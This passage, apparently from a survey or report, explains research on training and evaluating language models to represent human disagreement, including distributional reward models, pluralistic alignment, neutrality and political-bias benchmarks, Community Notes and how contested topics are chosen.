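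Language models used as judges have the same fault. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When prompts were vague, judges gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked the user what they meant. Training on such scores might teach a model not to ask what "moderate" means in a question about a moderate minimum wage.

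### Rewards with a spread

A single reward can't distinguish indifference from polarisation. If two answers have equal rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50–50 vote, but annotators might consider the answers equally good or strongly disagree about which is better.

Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward model gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards, with a mean and a variance. It computes the probability that the difference between two answers' rewards falls in each of several ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits these probabilities to the annotators' votes.

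Suppose two answers have the same mean reward and their rewards vary independently. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie and 14% will strongly prefer each answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model separated pairs of answers that strongly divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, where 0.5 is guessing. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the distributional model scored 0.62. The distributional model was also as good as the standard one at predicting which answer people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5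 raised the score from 0.48 or 0.49 to 0.65.

Despite this gain, a score of 0.65 means that the model still misranks about a third of such comparisons. A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent a split between annotators who give an answer 1 and those who give it 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a more flexible model whose reward distributions can have several peaks. They had several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 items where annotators were divided.

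Models that learn a variance from votes alone have a mathematical problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, tried to solve. If the rewards are independent bell curves with means r and standard deviations s, the chance that someone prefers A is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. The votes can't show which is right, so the size of a learned variance has no fixed meaning.

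Fang and colleagues set the scale by adding two labels per answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the low threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the high one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation about 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2.

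With labels from an existing reward model, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose to 82%, compared with 73% for the version without thresholds and 72% for a Bradley–Terry model. Better variances may not have caused this gain, because the labels also carry the existing reward model's information about quality. On another benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than the versions with thresholds. Because the labels came from software instead of people, the variances may partly measure how predictable the software's scores are.

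Fang and colleagues also used the variances to choose between candidate answers, and got better results when they penalised answers with high variance. A separate reward model scored those results, so they are evidence about general quality, not fairness to minorities. On a contested question, the same penalty would steer an assistant away from any answer that divides people, including a clear statement of a minority view.

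### A set of rewards that splits as people do

A developer can instead train several reward functions that disagree with each other. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who do. For the 60–40 vote, five equally weighted functions would be enough, with three preferring A and two preferring B. The calibration error is the average of

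(share of reward functions preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

over prompts and pairs of answers.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep a set's error to at most ε, however many annotators there are. The reason is that if each of k functions represents one annotator drawn at random, the average squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true vote share. This is never more than 1/(4k), and at least one set must do as well as the average. So 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair.

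The theorem says that such a set exists, not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method builds an approximate set one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the vote shares.
2. Calculate the remaining error on each pair.
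3. Train another reward model to predict that error.
4. Adjust the weights of all the models so far, and repeat.

They also show that a developer can remove reward functions with extreme views, but their limit on the resulting calibration error is loose. If the developer starts with a perfectly calibrated set and removes every function that disagrees with annotators more than three times as often as the best possible one, the typical error could still reach 50 points.

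Halpern and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and a fourth dataset that used model scores in place of human votes. On all four, two to four reward functions together had lower calibration error than any single function that always picks a winner. Using more than about six brought little further improvement. The functions also ranked new answers differently, including answers to prompts about controversial topics.

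The comparison is easier to win than it may sound, because a function that always picks a winner has an error of at least 0.16 on a pair split 60–40. A single Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 0.405 predicts that split perfectly. A set of reward functions has an advantage later, when the developer trains a separate assistant on each function. Each assistant may always give one answer, but together they can still divide 60–40.

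The reward functions don't necessarily correspond to groups of real people. If annotators split evenly on abortion and on the minimum wage, they could form two camps that disagree on both issues or four groups that cover every combination of views. The vote shares are the same either way. This makes the method usable without information about annotators, but a developer shouldn't present one of the functions as representing the views of religious or secular users.

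### Reasoning and disagreement

Some assistants also go through RLVR, which rewards them for finding one correct answer. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training affects how well models predict disagreement among annotators. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series, which write long chains of reasoning, with RLHF models built from the same base models. The RLHF models answered either directly or after ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They also varied model size, the use of examples and the method of obtaining percentages, and ran the resulting 60 setups on five datasets about hate speech, chatbot answers and emotions.

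On items where annotators disagreed, the RLVR-style models did better than the RLHF models in only 18% of matched comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the RLHF models in 70% of comparisons. The table shows how far the models' stated percentages were from the vote shares on those items, averaged over five model sizes, when the prompt contained no examples.

| Dataset | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, chain-of-thought | RLVR-style reasoning |
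|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 27 points | 20 points | 24 points |
| Hate speech | 23 points | 21 points | 22 points |
| Positive emotions | 29 points | 24 points | 26 points |
| Negative emotions | 28 points | 22 points | 26 points |
| Ambiguous emotions | 22 points | 19 points | 25 points |

The RLVR-style models did worse than chain-of-thought on every dataset, but better than direct answers on four of the five. With examples in the prompt, they did worse than direct answers on four datasets. Making them reason longer rarely helped. So the results don't suggest that reasoning itself is harmful.

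The test on divided items also has a serious weakness, because a model could do well by expressing doubt about everything. Ni and colleagues chose items on which the minority had between a third and half of the votes, so a model that always said 50% would never be more than 17 points off, a smaller error than every average in the table. On a random sample, which included many items that people agreed on, the RLVR-style models came closer to the vote shares in 62% of comparisons. These models may be more decisive in general, which would help when annotators agree and hurt when they don't.

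To explain the results, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart made different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered how people's backgrounds might differ. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, encourages R1's approach.

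That is plausible, but 40 items from one pair of models can't establish the cause, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer. The smaller R1 models also learned by imitating R1's output, without RLVR of their own. All of these models are old, and a newer model trained on a wider range of tasks might behave differently.

Ni and colleagues also point out that predicting disagreement and being calibrated are separate abilities, so these results don't show that RLVR-style models are poorly calibrated.

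### What to do with a split reward

Even a perfect estimate that people are split 60–40 doesn't determine what an assistant should say. Halpern and colleagues suggest picking one of their assistants at random for each request, choosing the one that best fits the user's stated preferences, or combining several assistants' answers.

Alternating between answers at random works well for stories, where variety across users is welcome and no version is wrong, but on abortion the answer each user gets would depend on chance. Matching the answer to the user avoids this but tells people what they already believe. Matching is reasonable for length and formatting, which cause much of the disagreement in preference data.

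Abstaining suits some sensitive questions. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population's views on highly contested issues, but warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful and that seemingly neutral wording can hide a bias. Using current reward models to decide when to abstain would also cause many needless refusals. If the scores for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 that catches half the divided pairs would also flag about 30% of the agreed ones. Most of the divided pairs it caught would concern style.

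A developer could also reward both sides of a contested question equally. But the best policy would then be the starting model, so the assistant would keep any bias it already had.

The remaining option is to describe the split to every user. But a 60–40 reward doesn't include each side's reasons or show whether people disagree about evidence, values or the length of the answer. To get descriptions that cover these, developers have to reward the content of the prose as well as the choice between answers.

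## Training models to set out several views in prose

Unlike a percentage, prose can show what people agree on, where they disagree and why. For example, economists can agree that a minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive to employ but disagree about how much power employers have to hold wages down.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect a range of views. An Overton-pluralistic model covers all the reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society accepts in public debate. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective on request, for example by making a trade unionist's case for a higher minimum wage. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does, which is what training on survey data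 aims for. Only an Overton-pluralistic model shows the disagreement to someone who asks an open question once.

### One question answered three ways

Here are three answers to the question "Does a moderate minimum wage reduce employment?" They begin with the same two sentences, and bold type marks the sentences that differ. The figures come from the estimates that Dube and Zipperer collected.

An overconfident answer:

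> A minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive to employ, but it can raise employment where employers have the power to hold wages down. The effect also depends on how high the minimum is. **Research has refuted the idea that moderate minimum wages cost jobs. Governments should therefore raise them.**

An evasive answer:

> A minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive to employ, but it can raise employment where employers have the power to hold wages down. The effect also depends on how high the minimum is. **Some economists argue that minimum wages cost jobs, while others argue that they don't. This is a complex issue, and the debate continues.**

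A calibrated answer:

> A minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive to employ, but it can raise employment where employers have the power to hold wages down. The effect also depends on how high the minimum is. **Most studies find small job losses or none. Across 72 published estimates, the median is a 1.3% fall in a group's employment when the minimum wage raises its pay by 10%, and for broad groups of low-wage workers the median is close to zero. But 29% of the studies put the fall at 4% or more, so larger losses are possible. Even people who agree on how many jobs are at stake can disagree about whether higher pay for other workers is worth it.**

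The overconfident answer treats a small median effect as a refutation, then moves from a factual claim to a policy recommendation. The evasive answer contains nothing false, but its last two sentences would fit almost any topic if the nouns were changed. The calibrated answer gives the likely size of the effect and the evidence for a larger one, and keeps the value judgement separate, but it is about twice as long. To train a model to give this kind of answer, a developer needs a reward that ranks it above the evasive one, and many rewards for balance don't reliably do that.

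### Rewarding a neutral point of view

*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) defines a good answer as one that follows an adapted version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. Four writers produced the SHQ-NPOV dataset, which contains 300 answers to queries on 89 topics, including the minimum wage. They made some answers one-sided on purpose. Three to five annotators then rated each answer from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral.

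The answers about lowering the US drinking age show what the annotators rewarded. An answer complaining that people under 21 can buy a gun but not a drink scored 0. Another began with "There are two main points of view", briefly gave each side's arguments, and scored 4. An answer that explained the risk to brain development and the legal age of adulthood scored 4.33.

The researchers trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, in three stages:

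1. They fine-tuned it on the 132 best answers.
2. They trained a reward model on all 300 answers to predict the annotators' scores. The one-sided answers are useful here because they show the reward model what to mark down.
3. They used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave to PaLM 2's own answers.

Each stage used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The test had 1,190 new queries, made by putting each of 119 topics into ten templates, some neutral and some leading. Thirty of the topics were absent from the training data. Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral, and other automated raters checked for supporting details and oversimplification. The table shows results for models that were also instructed to answer neutrally.

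| Training | Neutral, trained topics | Neutral, new topics | Supporting details, new topics | Oversimplified, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 96.9% | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.6% | 84.3% | 49.3% | 19.0% |
| Both | 99.0% | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

Training with LoRA on 300 examples worked as well on new topics as on trained ones. Updating all of the model's weights generalised less well, with the share of answers that included supporting details falling from 84% on trained topics to 63% on new ones.

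Much of the gain in neutrality came from the instruction, which alone raised the untrained model's score on the trained topics from 39.7% to 80.6%. The final rise from 97% to 99% means little, because the judge matched the human labels on only 95% of the original answers. The gains in detail are larger and more convincing, but a detail counted whether or not it was true, and Hoffmann and colleagues observed that the model still made some up.

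The evasive answer about the minimum wage might also score well under this reward, since it has the same two-sided pattern as the drinking-age answer that scored 4. Hoffmann and colleagues don't rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, because they want readers to understand why people hold each view. That approach suits a question like euthanasia better than an estimate of job losses.

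### Rewarding a balanced verdict

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses evasion directly. Its method, Political Consistency Training, combines two kinds of prompt, about 500 of each.

One kind is open-ended, such as "Tell me about" followed by a political topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two answers that seem neutral but covertly favour the left or the right. These serve as anchors. A judge model then places the trainee's answer on a five-point scale between the anchors, where the midpoint counts as balanced. It also rates the answer's helpfulness as 0, 1 or 2. Training multiplies the points for balance by the points for helpfulness:

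| Slant | Lists facts without evaluating them | Has substance but avoids a verdict | Reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Mild slant | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Strong slant | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

If training added the points instead, an empty but balanced answer would still get 4. When the points are multiplied, the evasive answer about the minimum wage would get at most 4, and perhaps 0, because the judge is told to treat conclusions such as "complex issue" as shallow. The calibrated answer could get 12. A mildly slanted verdict gets 6, so it is rewarded more than the evasive answer.

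Requiring an answer to commit to a judgement is reasonable for the minimum wage, where a model can reach a conclusion about the size of the effect. It is riskier for abortion. Although the judge accepts a nuanced conclusion, the reward could train a model to make a value judgement of its own. Many people on both sides reject a compromise on time limits, for example, even though it may look balanced.

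The other kind of prompt asks for one side, as in "Tell me how bad" followed by a left-wing or right-wing policy. The reward for these responses ranges from −4 to 2. A model loses points if it lists arguments for both sides instead of making the requested case, and earns the most if it supports the case with specific evidence and addresses strong objections. This part of the training is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism.

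Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They gave the model the same request about each topic in a pair, such as to argue that it is good. GPT-5.5 judged whether the two answers had a similar tone and whether each did what the user asked.

| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness |
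|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had the highest average score under all four judges that Phan and colleagues tried, but its score for tone ranged from 45% to 62% depending on the judge. Its training used the same list of 38 slanting techniques as the test, which gave it an advantage over the larger models.

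Prompting was less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the public instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its app, the score for tone rose to 50.8% but helpfulness fell to 52.4%. Some of that fall probably comes from the scoring, because the instructions tell the model to end one-sided pieces with opposing views, and the judge takes off points for discussing those views at length.

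Another weakness is defining balance as the midpoint between two answers from the same model. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the pair is lopsided, the trained model will inherit its slant. Even if the two answers are fair, the evidence on a question like the minimum wage may favor one side.

### Learning from slanted articles

Some developers may have no balanced examples to train on. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from slanted articles without picking up the slant. They proposed telling the model what standard each training example meets, then asking for a higher standard when people use the model.

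Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses to 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each response from a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative point of view. Llama 3.1 8B was then fine-tuned on these responses, with a label in each prompt that named the point of view. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. Training rewarded the model only for imitating the examples, so only the label prompts it to give an unbiased response.

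After training on articles with accurate labels, the model gave even-handed answers to 64.8% of pairs of opposing requests. That share was 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled, so the benefit came from accurate labels and not from the extra text. Refusals also became rarer.

However, Llama scored 82.0% before any of this training, though it refused more often. The labels therefore limited the damage from slanted data, but the experiment doesn't show that they can make a model more balanced than it was before training. The method could still be useful if slanted articles contain knowledge that a developer wants the model to learn. Harris and colleagues used a related Claude model as the grader and treat their results as a rough indication.

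### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Harris and colleagues took their test from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political sides. A grader model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

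The table gives the share of pairs that counted as even-handed in Anthropic's own November 2025 results and in later tests of newer models.

| Developer | Anthropic | Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | Not tested |
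| DeepSeek | Not tested | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different graders and set the models up differently. Anthropic, for example, gave its own models their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Consistency training raised Qwen3-14B from 82% to 98% on this test. This result is better evidence than the model's score on the 50 topic pairs, because the test's requests are worded quite differently from the training prompts.

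A model can score highly without presenting both sides to users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. Two essays can pass if they are equally one-sided or equally inaccurate. The test mainly measures whether a model treats both sides alike, so it wouldn't reliably distinguish between the three answers about the minimum wage.

Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and Anthropic's main grader agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

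OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer on its own. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. A grader model checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

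The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI says GPT-5 models score about 30% lower than earlier ones, but doesn't give their exact scores. Bias was most common in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions.

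The check for uneven coverage comes close to measuring Overton pluralism, and it would probably catch the overconfident answer about the minimum wage. But vagueness isn't one of the five faults, so an answer can do well by mentioning both sides without indicating the weight of the evidence.

### Asking people on both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, replaced grader models with 7,434 Americans. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of as much as possible and about equally. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap

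|s₁ − s₂|

among the answers on the Pareto frontier. An answer is on this frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other.

The study covered 20 issues, including a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged, and collected eight AI answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one balanced answer with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Participants gave their own position on four issues, then rated one answer on each. The ratings measured agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", with 0.5 meaning neutral and 0.75 meaning "agree".

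| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Grok's ordinary answers show why equal approval isn't enough. The gap in approval between the two sides was as small for these answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. On 12 of the 20 issues, the balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality.

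On average, each side's approval was also only 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that argued that side's case. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some participants objected to seeing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

Of the three tests, this one best measures whether people find an answer fair, because it asks people who disagree. It also doesn't force every issue onto a single left–right scale. But people can approve of an inaccurate answer, and the winning format is close to the evasive answer about the minimum wage. Participants praised balanced answers for clarity less often than ordinary ones, and the few who disliked them were more likely to complain of false balance. Stray and colleagues expect people to punish misleading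 arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards the truth, but they haven't tested this.

They also discuss OvertonScore, a measure by Poole-Dayan and colleagues of how many of the acceptable views an answer includes. It comes closest to the definition of Overton pluralism, but adding another view always raises the score, even if the answer becomes too long to be useful.

### Should an answer include the model's own assessment?

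Critics can object that balanced prose hides what a model would conclude if pressed. Phan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of US policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale where a simulated Kamala Harris scores −9.6 and a simulated Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Consistency training moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still had a clear lean although its prose had become much more balanced. A forced choice may not reveal a considered assessment. But if the lean affects which arguments a model selects, stating it openly might help users allow for it.

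The usual reply is that an assistant with millions of users shouldn't steer their opinions, since it could push them all in the same direction. Anthropic has trained Claude on this principle, using statements such as "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion" on topics like abortion and gun control. Some evidence supports this worry. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment by Potter and colleagues with 935 voters, in which brief conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among about 20% of his supporters.

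The reply is persuasive for value judgements, where a model has no special authority, but much weaker for evidence. Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. On the minimum wage, a model should therefore say that most studies find small job losses or none, even if this makes some users more likely to support an increase. It can leave users to decide how many job losses they would accept.

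Separating the two isn't always this easy. Stray and colleagues note that people's values also affect which sources and methods they trust. Even the calibrated answer puts the median estimate before the studies that found large losses, and a writer more worried about unemployment might have reversed the order.

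## Who decides that a topic is contested

Every method of training models to express disagreement depends on choices that someone makes before training starts. Soft labels depend on which annotators a developer recruits, jury learning on who designs the jury, and calibration rewards on which questions the developer thinks have a known answer. A reward for balanced prose needs a list of topics on which balance is appropriate. Training can't correct a bad choice, because a model learns just as readily from a bad list.

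### Researchers and their lists

Hoffmann and colleagues hand-picked the 119 topics they used to train and test a neutral writing style. They started from lists of controversial topics on a university library's website and on ProCon, which sets out arguments for and against. They left out topics with a scientific consensus and topics that put some people's dignity in question. They kept ethical dilemmas without a clear answer if their writers agreed that large parts of the population were on different sides.

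The resulting list doesn't follow these rules closely. It includes genetically modified organisms, alternative medicine and the teaching of creationism in schools. Each raises questions of value, such as what public schools may teach, and questions that science has answered, such as whether species evolved. One test prompt asks what the model thinks of alternative medicine. A balanced answer might be appropriate if the topic were yoga for back pain, but it would be false balance on homeopathy. The list also includes gay marriage and women's rights, which many people would say put someone's dignity in question.

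Hoffmann and colleagues took an American point of view because they had limited resources, and they note that gun control divides Americans much more than Europeans. Their four writers were an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, living in Brazil, France and the United States. The group was varied for its size but included no Protestants, the largest religious group in the United States.

Using a language model to choose topics produces a longer list, but someone still has to write the model's instructions. Phan and colleagues began with about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, where editors record articles that attract persistent disputes. They told a language model to keep topics that are politically or socially controversial and divide left from right in US or Western politics, which left about 500. Nancy Pelosi stayed on the list, but the model could drop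 a border dispute between two Asian countries because its instructions excluded regional conflicts without a clear American left and right.

A more serious problem is that neither step involves checking the evidence. Wikipedia editors argue about many questions that researchers have answered, and some of them, such as whether humans are warming the climate, also divide American political parties. If such a topic passes the filter, training rewards an answer halfway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted account.

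Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone. Their list of slanting techniques includes false balance and "weaponized nuance", which means calling a question complex to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. This gives consensus positions some protection, but only if the judge model correctly identifies them. The model that filters the topics also summarises the typical left-wing and right-wing positions on each one, so it determines both that a dispute has two sides and what those sides are, and a view that fits neither side could be left out.

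### Crowds and Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X doesn't simply count the ratings. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the formula behind this system, called Community Notes, for volunteer u's rating of note n:

r_un = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

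Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, h_u is how generously the volunteer usually rates notes, and f_u and g_n are the positions of the volunteer and the note on a scale that roughly tracks ideology. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. X shows the note to the public if i_n is at least 0.4.

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, and volunteers form two camps with positions of 1 and −1. The larger camp, with 70% of the volunteers, rates a note 1, and the smaller camp rates it 0. The average rating is 0.7, which is 0.4 above the baseline, so a simple average would get the note published. The formula instead requires 0.3 + i + g = 1 and 0.3 + i − g = 0, which gives i = 0.2. That is too low, so the note stays hidden.

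This design stops a majority from publishing whatever it likes, but it can give each camp a veto over settled facts. If the note in the example said that vaccines don't cause autism, it would stay hidden because 30% of the volunteers rejected it.

In September 2022, the platform began to judge volunteers by whether their ratings matched each note's final status, and new volunteers had to build up a good enough record before they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after 1 October 2022. The share of posts whose first note eventually earned "helpful" status rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics. Both shares rose partly because the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. Notes on controversial topics therefore became less likely to succeed only relative to other notes. In the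 first 12 weeks, the gap widened by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16).

Alimohammadi and colleagues think volunteers in the minority began to rate as they expected the majority to. In their model, a volunteer's rating is

ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

where ρ is the weight on the volunteer's own view. Someone who thinks a note deserves 0 but expects the consensus to be 1 will give it 0.2 if ρ is 0.8, and 0.6 if ρ is 0.4. The researchers assume that ρ falls as a note becomes more controversial, which would mean that people hide their views most where disagreement is most informative.

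Some of the data fit this account. The share of volunteers on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and minority volunteers shifted their ratings away from controversial notes by 7.5 points compared with everyone else. Among 1,202 volunteers active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their ideological match with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53, but that could also mean they had become less partisan. Elon Musk bought the company within four weeks of the cutoff date, and Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of topics can't identify the cause.

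Even in this study of a crowd, researchers had to decide what was controversial. For their main results, they flagged topics with a reputation for polarisation, including public health, so a note correcting a vaccine myth could count as controversial. They got similar results when they instead classified notes by their positions on the ideological scale.

### Experts and editorial standards

Experts can judge evidence that most annotators have never read. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, turns experts' judgements into rules for an automated judge. Forum AI's staff interviewed senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors, about how they would assess particular AI answers. The staff then drafted editorial standards from the interviews, had other experts apply them, and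 rewrote the unclear ones.

The neutrality standards depend on the type of prompt. An answer to a "should" question has to be balanced, while an essay that argues one side is neutral if the user asked for it. Treating strong and weak evidence as equal counts as a fault. These rules are sensible, but the judgment depends largely on how the judge classifies the prompt. "Should governments raise the minimum wage?" and "Does a minimum wage reduce employment?" fall under different rules, although both are contested.

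Two experts who applied the neutrality standards independently had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about whether claims were true, with a score of only 0.39 in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test that applies the standards to answers about the news. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, experts could reasonably differ over whether "most states" openly say that the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem.

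Under the NewsBench rules, experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark it true in cases of legitimate disagreement. A flat statement that moderate minimum wages reduce employment could therefore pass as true, and so could a flat statement that they don't. The factual test would miss false confidence on the questions where it is most likely, so the neutrality test would have to catch it.

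High agreement on neutrality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team revised rules that experts applied inconsistently. Strict guidelines can make annotators agree on a poor label, as in Aroyo and Welty's Monica Lewinsky example. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that expert intuition is reliable when people get regular feedback but tends to fail in long-range political forecasting. People who judge political neutrality rarely get feedback that shows when they are wrong.

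When Forum AI's experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The final label doesn't show that experts were divided over whether an answer was neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that single labels hide meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to record it. They also say that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

The standards that Wilde and colleagues describe class the news channel Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT, but class the BBC as independent. Al Jazeera receives funding from Qatar and says it is editorially independent. Its disputed classification affects the source-quality score of any answer that cites the channel.

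The choice of test can make a large difference to a model's results. Grok 4.3 was far behind GPT-5.5 when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but on NewsBench's neutrality test it scored 70% to GPT-5.5's 75%. The tests measure different things, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but developers who trained models on different tests could end up with quite different ideas of neutrality.

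### Companies

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, remain accurate on politically sensitive topics, and try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". It also describes controversial subjects as ones on which "reasonable people disagree".

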